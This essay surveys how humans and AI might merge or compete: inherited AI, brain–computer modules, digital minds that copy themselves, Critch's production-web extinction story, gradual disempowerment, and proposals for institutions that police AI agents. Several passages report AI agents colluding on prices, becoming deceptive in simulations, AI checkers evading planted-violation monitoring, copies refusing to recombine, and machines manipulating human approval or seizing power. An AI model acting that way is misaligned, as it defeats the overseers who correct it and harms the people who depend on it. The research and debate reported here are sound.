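"Autogenic" means that a lineage produces the new part from within itself, as humans produced AI. One of Rainey's biological examples is a contagious tumour in dogs, which began as one dog's cells and now spreads from dog to dog as a separate lineage. The tumour remained a parasite, but he argues that a lineage with this kind of origin could instead become part of its host's reproduction. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey does not predict this for humans and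 AI and only sets out how to recognise it.

Inherited AI is Rainey's clearest candidate for an autogenic transition, but AI may change too fast for the transition to happen. Suppose a company updates everyone's AI twice a year, and each update erases 10 percent of what distinguishes one family's AI from another's. After 25 years, or 50 updates, only about half a percent of the difference would remain. The children's AI would resemble the company's latest product far more than it resembled their parents' AI, and selection would have almost no inherited differences to act on. Even with perfect inheritance, a modest advantage would take thousands of years to spread through human generations.

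Companies could go through a similar change much faster. They compete but seldom reproduce, because a new company has to train its staff and build up its routines. Rainey points out that if AI held a company's knowledge and decision procedures, the owners could copy the AI, hire new people and have a second company much like the first. Schönfeldt reaches a similar preliminary conclusion in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, and adds that this could happen unintentionally. But the employees would still have children independently of the company's reproduction. By the standard of the complex cell, this would be only half a transition, because the AI and its routines would form the lineage and people would be a resource it recruits. Rainey expects such companies to select and keep people who comply with the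 AI's routines.

People might not fare much better in a full transition. The partners that formed the complex cell ended up unequal, although biologists call such a union of unrelated partners "egalitarian". The archaeon's side gave rise to the nucleus, while the bacterium, which became the mitochondrion, lost most of its genes and came under the nucleus's control. Rainey warns that humans could likewise become essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried, because past transitions in which the parts lost their autonomy also produced more complex and stable forms of life. However, we can infer little from the stability of the whole about how a part that can think would feel about its position.

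### Reproducing as one and thinking as one

*From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) distinguishes an evolutionary individual, which selection acts on as a whole, from a cognitive individual, whose parts jointly maintain and revise what the whole knows. For example, a beehive reproduces as a unit, but this doesn't show that it has a single mind. A person and a machine could likewise become one kind of individual without becoming the other.

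Shi describes five levels of integration. At the first, a person uses a tool and could put it down without changing how they think. At the second, which Shi considers common today, AI finds and organises information for the person. At the third, the partners have stable routines in which each one's next step depends on the other's. At the fourth, the state of the combined system depends on a shared history. At the fifth, person and machine would share memories of events, use them for many purposes and correct them together. Nobody has shown that any pair has reached this level.

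One test would be whether a person's recollections change the machine's records and those records later change what the person remembers or concludes. A navigation system doesn't meet this test, even if its user depends on it. Shi also requires that the human keep authorship and control, which seems to mix the question of whether the two form one mind with the question of whether the union is good for the person. A union in which the machine set the goals might be bad for the person but could still think as a single mind.

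*Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) classifies the technologies that could link minds according to how directly they act on the brain and in how many directions information flows.

| | Few senders and receivers | Many members exchanging information |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect, such as speech or text | DigiMinds: a group chat | NetMinds: software that combines thousands of judgements |
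| Direct stimulation of the brain | UniMinds: today's brain-to-brain links | MacroMinds: many brains and an AI, all connected |

UniMinds and MacroMinds can be weak, meaning the members only collaborate, or strong, meaning a new joint entity appears. No strong version exists. Lyreskog and colleagues argue that people might join a collective mind without noticing. In one experiment they discuss, three monkeys used brain signals to steer a marker in three dimensions, but each controlled only two of the dimensions. They solved the task together without knowing the others existed. The best-known philosophical accounts of joint action, however, require every member to intend to act together.

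### Minds made of exchangeable modules

A union could also be looser, with parts that people add, remove and swap. Users of AI image generators already customise a large model with small add-ons, which they can blend in different proportions. Millidge (2023), in *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, expects this to develop into an ecosystem of mental modules that people could use through brain–computer interfaces (BCIs). A person might add a language or a new sense, or exchange memories directly with someone else.

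The module and the brain would need a shared representation. AI models represent a concept as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and Millidge thinks the brain's own code is so similar that a fairly simple formula could translate between them. In the simplest case,

y = Wx

where x is a list of measurements of brain activity, y is the embedding and W is a table of numbers that engineers have to find. With 1,000 numbers on each side, W has a million entries. Each matched pair of x and y gives 1,000 equations, so 1,000 varied examples would be enough if the recordings were perfect, and a person could provide them in an afternoon. Linear formulas can in fact predict part of the brain's response to speech from a language model's internal states. But predicting part of a response is much easier than putting a thought into a brain.

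The connection would also need enough bandwidth, which Millidge considers the only fundamental obstacle. A small add-on made of 10 million 16-bit numbers contains 160 million bits, which would take about six months to absorb at the 10 bits per second at which people seem to act on information. The add-on could stay in the machine and exchange only questions and answers with the brain, but the person would then be consulting a skill more than possessing it. For comparison, the two halves of a human brain communicate through about 200 million nerve fibres, nearly 200,000 times the number of electrodes on Neuralink's implant.

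The brain and the implant's software would both have to keep learning. The signals an implant picks up change over days and weeks, so its software has to adjust, and the brain needs practice to make sense of a new input. If a supplier replaced a module with one that used a different internal code, the user might have to start learning again. A common standard would prevent this but would also let harmful modules spread more easily. One reader of Millidge's essay worries about "virus-skills" that replicate from mind to mind. Such a module would resemble a mitochondrion that copies itself quickly and wastes energy, and a modular mind would need some way to suppress it.

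### Would merging keep people relevant?

Millidge believes people must eventually merge with AI to keep up with it, but the human part may slow the union down. Suppose the machine part works 10,000 times as fast as a person, so that it finishes a year of non-stop human work in 53 minutes. If the person spends five minutes approving the plan, the union takes about 10 percent longer than the machine would alone. If the person does just 1 percent of the work, the union takes 3.7 days, about a hundred times as long as the machine alone. Competition would therefore favour unions that left less and less to the person. Another reader similarly asks why the whole mind shouldn't be artificial if downloaded skills have to go into the artificial part because neurons can't rewire fast enough.

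Biology has an example of a partner that became unnecessary after two billion years of partnership. In 2016 researchers reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe from the gut of a chinchilla, has no mitochondria at all. It gets its energy without oxygen, and genes acquired from bacteria took over the last essential job that mitochondria did for its ancestors.

A person who contributes no useful work might still supply the union's goals, which takes very little time, as the five-minute approval shows. But the machine would prepare the plans and could present them in whatever way won approval. A reader asks why people would control an AI better through an implant than through a keyboard, since the implant would carry signals in both directions. A machine that can write to the brain might alter the goals it is supposed to serve.

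Humans could also contribute legal standing. A person can sign contracts, hold property and vote, while current law gives AI none of these rights. A machine might keep a human partner to gain access to them, but the arrangement would last only as long as the law did. The partner might have no more influence than a director who signs whatever the real owners provide. The price could also be very low, because billions of people could offer the same service.

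Ownership is a stronger protection, but people can own machines and receive the income from them without an implant. This is a better argument for giving people shares in the machines than for connecting their brains to them. People might still merge out of curiosity or for the pleasure of understanding more, even if merging didn't help them compete.

### Counting minds that split and recombine

Digital minds could split and merge with each other far more easily than people could merge with them. In a town with 1,000 human voters and one digital mind, the mind could split into 1,001 identical minds before an election, outvote the humans, and recombine afterwards. If every mind that existed on election day had a vote, the mind that copied itself fastest would win. The town could instead give one vote to each original mind, but then copies that had lived apart for fifty years and held very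 different views would still have to share a vote.

The town could instead keep the total number of votes fixed when minds copy themselves or merge. Each of N copies would get 1/N of the original's vote, and a merged mind would get the sum of its parts' votes. But a million separate minds descended from one would then share a single vote, and a merged mind could have a million. As long as minds can copy themselves freely, the town can't both give every separate mind an equal vote and stop copying from affecting elections.

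Recombining the copies by averaging the changes in their weights would also shrink a change that only one of the 1,001 made to about a thousandth of its strength. A copy that had come to love the town during the day might refuse to recombine, because almost no trace of that love would remain in the merged mind. Copies that refused would survive to multiply the next morning, so selection would favour refusal unless the others enforced the agreement, much as a body must restrain cells that divide on their own.

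Counting victims is no easier. Suppose someone deletes 1,000 of the 1,001 copies three hours after the split. If each copy counts as a separate mind, 1,000 have died, but if only lineages count, nobody has died because one copy survives. A court could instead measure the experience lost, but that depends on how fast the copies were thinking. Each deleted copy would have had three hours of experience that the survivor did not share if it ran at human speed, or about 3.4 years if it ran at ten thousand times that speed.

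Lyreskog and colleagues raise the same problem for two people who join their brains, do something wrong and then separate. Both might be responsible, or perhaps neither is, because the agent that acted no longer exists. They tentatively suggest treating a collective mind as one individual if nobody can separate its members, and otherwise holding each member responsible for what they intended or could have foreseen. This approach works better for linked brains than for averaged copies. If one copy committed a crime before recombining, nobody could extract it from the merged mind, and punishing the whole would also punish 1,000 innocent copies.

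Membership may also change between the offence and the trial. If a large collective mind replaced a random 1 percent of its members every month, only about 30 percent of the members at the time of the offence would remain after ten years, and most of the punishment would fall on members who joined later.

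## Could shared rules keep such a world stable?

A town's voting rules or a court's sentences would have little effect unless minds far stronger than the town obeyed them. Rules may need enforcement even when every member is good, because good members can together produce a bad result. Suppose 100 companies each have an AI that faithfully serves its owners. Each company can earn $10 million by doing something that costs every company, itself included, $200,000. Each AI recommends going ahead, because its owners gain $9.8 million whatever the others do. When all 100 go ahead, each company gains $10 million but loses $20 million. The owners could agree to stop, but each would then profit by breaking the agreement, so somebody has to enforce it.

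### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch turned this problem into a story about human extinction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that recommends better business decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers at the most automated companies. These companies make materials, buildings and machines, and they increasingly trade with each other. Critch calls them the production web because together they can keep going without anything from outside.

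People are pleased at first, since goods are cheap and plentiful. But banks run by people are too slow for the web, so its companies switch to digital currencies and regulators can no longer trace their payments. Competition law doesn't help, because regulators applying it look for harm to consumers, who seem to be better off. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories have strong defences and people depend on them for basic needs, so the companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

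Critch tells the story in four versions. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. All four versions end the same way because companies in each face the same pressure to produce more and faster. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it continues whichever company or machine carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one member wanders off. Improving one AI or one company would therefore not be enough, so he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

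In the fastest version, trading programs win people over with free houses and then build factories that build more factories. Each factory takes six hours to assemble and produces five more a day, so one could become a million in eight or nine days. Three rival factory-builders keep the peace by agreeing to divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors, but people still die out.

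Critics argue that competition explains why the companies in the story would invest as much as possible, but not why nobody would ever enjoy the results. A company whose AI really served its shareholders could produce as fast as its rivals and still spend the proceeds on people. An honest AI chief executive would also warn its board. These critics conclude that the AIs in the story are simply misaligned, and that their number hardly matters.

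This is a strong objection to the idea that perfectly faithful AIs would drift into catastrophe. But a board that has told its AI to make decisions in milliseconds will rarely talk with it, and each board may fear losing its market if it alone slows down. The story makes most sense as a failed bargain between the boards. How likely that failure is depends on whether their AIs could make the kind of binding agreements that states lack.

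### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies, without assuming a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by the machines. Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well, it argues, partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, pay for labour equals about 60 percent of economic output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse to shoot.

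If AI does the work, spreads the ideas and staffs the army, that dependence ends and the deliberate controls weaken too. This could happen without anyone intending it, because companies, governments and individuals would each adopt AI for its immediate benefits.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small cultural example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became hostile. Posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, behaves similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but the pattern persists partly because machines reproduce it easily.

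Kulveit and colleagues argue that the restraints we normally expect governments, markets and culture to place on one another can backfire. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and use the money to support everyone. People would still have incomes, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. A government that protected people from manipulative AI-made culture would also gain power over what they see and believe. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of human influence.

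Their closest existing comparison is with states that live on oil income and often give their citizens little say. The comparison supports the mechanism, but the outcome isn't inevitable. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Norway is only a mild test, though, because its citizens still work and pay taxes.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that in such accounts people hardly resist and feedback only makes matters worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening, argue about it and fight back. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could cause an upheaval before any AI was able to cause one. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't improve the chances of a good outcome, since the upheaval could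 be a war. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and policing to make protest much harder, so resistance would probably have to come early.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes two other objections. Handing decisions to AI with good values might be an improvement, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. And unlike a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of influence may give people time to deal with problems as they emerge. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* describes how alignment researchers often leave the problem to future aligned AIs. But most AIs would probably work for companies, ministries and armies, and an AI that faithfully served a ministry might have no reason to help citizens reduce the ministry's power.

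### Five proposals

Evans and colleagues want developers to put as much effort into institutions for AI agents as into the agents themselves. A court works because judges, lawyers and jurors have fixed duties, whoever fills the roles. AI agents could fill similar roles alongside people, and AI systems with different values could check each other. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring program for discrimination, while a court's AI might check whether the government's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Evans and colleagues call this institutional alignment, and contrast it with training each agent separately through human feedback, which they think can't scale to billions of agents.

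Tomašev and colleagues propose more detailed rules for a market in which AI agents trade inside a closed environment with guarded connections to the outside. Each agent has an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner, so it can't escape a bad reputation by changing its name. Agents pay taxes on the harm they cause others, such as filling a shared database with near-duplicates. If activity suddenly accelerates or one group starts to monopolise computing power, circuit breakers first slow down the agents concerned or charge them more, and in the worst case halt everything inessential.

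An agent must also deposit a bond before it takes on risky work, and loses the bond if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. To deter cheating, the expected loss must exceed the gain. If an agent could gain $1 million by cheating and keep it even if caught, a 50 percent chance of detection would require a bond of more than $2 million, and a 1 percent chance would require more than $100 million. With a $100 million bond, one wrongful judgement per thousand jobs would cost honest agents an average of $100,000 per job, and weaker agents might never be able to afford the deposit.

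In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects to letting one agent plan a task, carry it out and judge the result. In Ruan's scheme, one branch sets the rules for a task, another does the work inside protected hardware, and a third checks the output before anything irreversible happens. The scheme comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it relies on a blockchain and a digital token from Ruan's own organisation.

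Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson prefer to avoid a central authority. In *Gaming the Future* (2022), they argue that civilisation improves mainly through voluntary dealings that leave each party better off by its own standards. They would protect this process by making coercion difficult. Their model comes from computer security, where a well-designed system gives each component only the permissions it needs, so an intruder who breaks into one component gains little control over the others. They propose that many parties jointly run and monitor defences against physical threats, so nobody gets a monopoly of force.

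Veitas and Weinbaum would replace fixed hierarchies, including nation states, with temporary coalitions that form around shared interests, as happens in open-source software and academic research. They expect technology to make resources so abundant that no one needs to compete for them.

Abundance might not last long. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun's output is roughly 20 trillion times greater. If a population of minds started at humanity's current energy use and doubled it every month, it would need the Sun's entire output in less than four years. At 3 percent annual growth, reaching that point would take about a thousand years. Temporary coalitions could suit minds with modest wants, but the coalitions would need a way to restrain a member that wanted everything.

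### Rules among present AI agents

In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested whether rules could stop AI agents from colluding when they ran competing firms in a simulated market. They did 90 runs under each of three conditions. With no rule against collusion, severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs. A ban in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. When a separate system watched for collusion and applied published penalties, severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent. This is good evidence that penalties work better than instructions on these agents, but the agents could not have overpowered the system that punished them.

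Agents can also do the punishing themselves. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models contribute to a shared fund and choose between a group with no sanctions and one whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. Some non-reasoning models kept cooperation high. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 cooperated much less, so better reasoning doesn't automatically make agents willing to support shared rules.

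Ruan cites a simulated economy in which 31.4 percent of agents became deceptive during crises, though nothing explicitly rewarded deception. Those agents gained wealth 234 percent faster than honest ones. Ruan blames the lack of enforcement, which is plausible, but running the same economy with enforcement would test this directly.

### Who could enforce the rules?

The table shows how each proposal would deal with four problems that become much harder among superintelligences.

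| Proposal | Enforcement | Collusion | Attack | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles and mutual checks | Public AI systems and people | Auditors with different values | No specific defence | The duties of a role stay the same |
| Market rules | Overseers, AI judges and automatic limits | Searches for suspicious patterns; lost bonds | Closed environments and security standards | Repeated certification |
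| Separation of powers | An independent checking branch | Separate branches | Protected hardware | New versions still face outside checks |
| Voluntary cooperation | Many parties together | No monopoly of force | Secure software and joint defences | Permissions stay limited |
| Temporary coalitions | No fixed authority | Members can leave | Abundance removes a motive | Members can form new coalitions |

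While a human judge spends eight hours on a case, a mind running a million times faster has the equivalent of about 900 years to prepare its next move. People could write rules in advance, but fast minds or automatic mechanisms would have to enforce most of them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who are supposed to approve its actions.

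Automatic pauses can work well. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes, and a five-second halt in trading of an important futures contract helped end the fall. To a mind a million times faster than a person, five seconds would feel like 58 days. But a halt in trading doesn't stop anyone from thinking, so a long pause for human review would give the fastest minds even more time to plan. The pause would have to cut off their computing power too, so someone else would have to control the electricity.

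Differences in power are harder to overcome than differences in speed. Slow minds can appoint fast enforcers, but a member stronger than all the others combined can ignore any penalty and seize the institution that holds its bond. None of the five proposals works against such a member. They require several strong members who can together restrain any one of them, and who have a reason to do so when the victim is weak.

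### Could the enforcers collude?

Suppose four AI checkers each miss 10 percent of violations. Only one violation in 10,000 gets past all four if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten does if they are copies that miss the same violations. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that such a failure can look exactly like success, because every checker confidently agrees and the person in charge sees a thoroughly checked result. Ruan's three branches would offer little protection if the same model ran all of them.

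Enforcers might also collude deliberately. Banning communication wouldn't be enough to prevent this, since the GPT-4 agents that set prices kept them high without exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching transaction records for circular payments and signs of price-fixing. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model would report violations planted by the researchers. A colluding checker that can't tell planted violations from real ones has to report both or risk exposure. But a superintelligence might easily recognise violations planted by people.

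Enforcers of different kinds would probably share fewer blind spots, but each might still favour its own kind. A court of only digital minds would therefore protect biological ones poorly.

### Is attack cheaper than defence?

Decentralised defence works best where protecting something takes fewer resources than destroying it. Present AI agents are far from meeting that condition. Ruan cites a benchmark in which mixed attacks on agents succeeded 84.3 percent of the time on average. But software can be much safer. seL4, the core of an operating system, has a mathematical proof that its code does what its specification requires. The proof covers only about 8,700 lines of code but took roughly 20 person-years, which is far too expensive for most software. AI that writes millions of lines of checked proof could make such proofs routine. They would still not protect a system from faulty hardware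 or a corrupt administrator.

Physical attacks are harder to stop. An engineered virus could spread to billions of people, each of whom would need protection, while a digital mind that released it would be immune. A strong electromagnetic pulse could destroy chips but leave brains unharmed. Nuclear powers have partly restrained each other because a major war would probably ruin both sides. In a mixed world, some weapons would harm only one kind of mind, so fear of shared destruction would be a weaker restraint.

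Deterrence can also fail by accident. Critch describes two countries that threaten each other with automatic annihilation until one detection system malfunctions and starts a war. In a second version, people make the final decision, but the faulty system gives them false information and war still starts.

### Would the rules survive redesign?

A superintelligence that accepts a rule today may be a very different mind next year. It helps to attach rules to roles rather than to particular minds, just as a court can keep its procedures when its judges change. Limiting the permissions of each role also helps, because the limits still apply after the mind changes. But a role only specifies behaviour, so a redesigned mind could behave well until it found a way around the limits.

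Inspectors would struggle to keep up. If a member redesigned itself every day and an inspection took a week, the inspectors would be seven versions behind. The market's rules could bar each new version until it passed inspection, but members that accepted the delay would fall behind those that left. Tomašev and colleagues recognise safer agents may cost more and run more slowly. They hope safety certificates will command higher prices, which depends on customers caring enough about safety to pay more.

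Shared rules would need to change over time, because members cleverer than those who wrote them would find loopholes. The United States has amended its constitution 27 times in more than 230 years. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a human would do 230 years' worth of thinking in about two hours. People could hardly follow rules that changed fast enough for such minds, let alone vote on them.

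### Would the strong protect the weak for their own sake?

Rules need no outside enforcer if every powerful member prefers to keep them. A strong mind might protect weaker ones because it could be weak itself one day. Suppose it could gain 5 units by seizing a neighbour's resources, but doing so would destroy a custom of restraint. If a stronger mind ever overtook it, that custom would save it 100 units. Restraint is the better choice if the chance of being overtaken is above 5 percent. The stronger mind would have the same reason to keep the custom, because something stronger still might overtake it.

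Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, expects a related kind of stability in a network where AIs, people and companies depend on each other. The AIs have a strong reason to avoid a collapse because it would prevent them from reaching their goals. Inoue also lists ways such an order could fail, including short-term opportunism, exhausted shared resources and errors that spread through the network. Like the 100 companies, which would all have preferred restraint, members of the network are likely to act opportunistically and overuse shared resources even if they all fear a collapse, because a single violation rarely causes one.

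The custom of restraint fails when a strong mind is confident it will stay ahead. If it puts its chance of falling behind at 1 percent, it gains 5 units by seizing the resources and loses 1 unit on average. The custom also fails if later minds have no reason to continue it. A newcomer might not know or care how its predecessors behaved.

The custom of sparing weaker minds could also fail if physical limits set a maximum possible capability. The first mind to reach that maximum and secure its position would have nothing to fear, so it would have no selfish reason to spare the next strongest. The next strongest could foresee this and would then gain nothing by sparing those below it, and so on down to the weakest. Uncertainty about who is strongest, or whether any mind has reached the limit, would prevent the custom from failing in this way.

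People face a more serious difficulty, because a superintelligence might become weaker than another superintelligence but will probably never become as weak as a human. A rule that protects only superintelligences would protect it just as well as a rule that protects everyone, and would require it to give up less. It might still prefer the broader rule, because a much stronger mind could use the same reasoning to exclude it. That won't help people if the superintelligences can agree on which minds to protect and trust each other to keep the agreement.

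In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom argues that minds much more powerful than any on Earth may already exist, such as advanced alien civilisations, the creators of a simulation we live in, or a god. He calls them the cosmic host and thinks they may have norms for how minds should behave. In his view, a new superintelligence should therefore try to fit in with those norms, as a modest newcomer would. Even the strongest mind on Earth would have a lasting reason for restraint if it took the possibility of a cosmic host seriously, because it could never rule out a stronger one elsewhere.

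Nobody has observed a cosmic host or knows its norms, which is the idea's obvious weakness. An alien civilisation might need millions of years to punish anyone on Earth, whereas the creators of a simulation could do so immediately and no defence would stop them. The host's members could have colluded on norms that suit only themselves. A superintelligence might also redesign itself, recalculate the probability that a host exists and decide it is too low to matter. Even if the host is real and its norms are strict, they might govern how a newcomer should treat other superintelligences more than how it should treat the people who made it.
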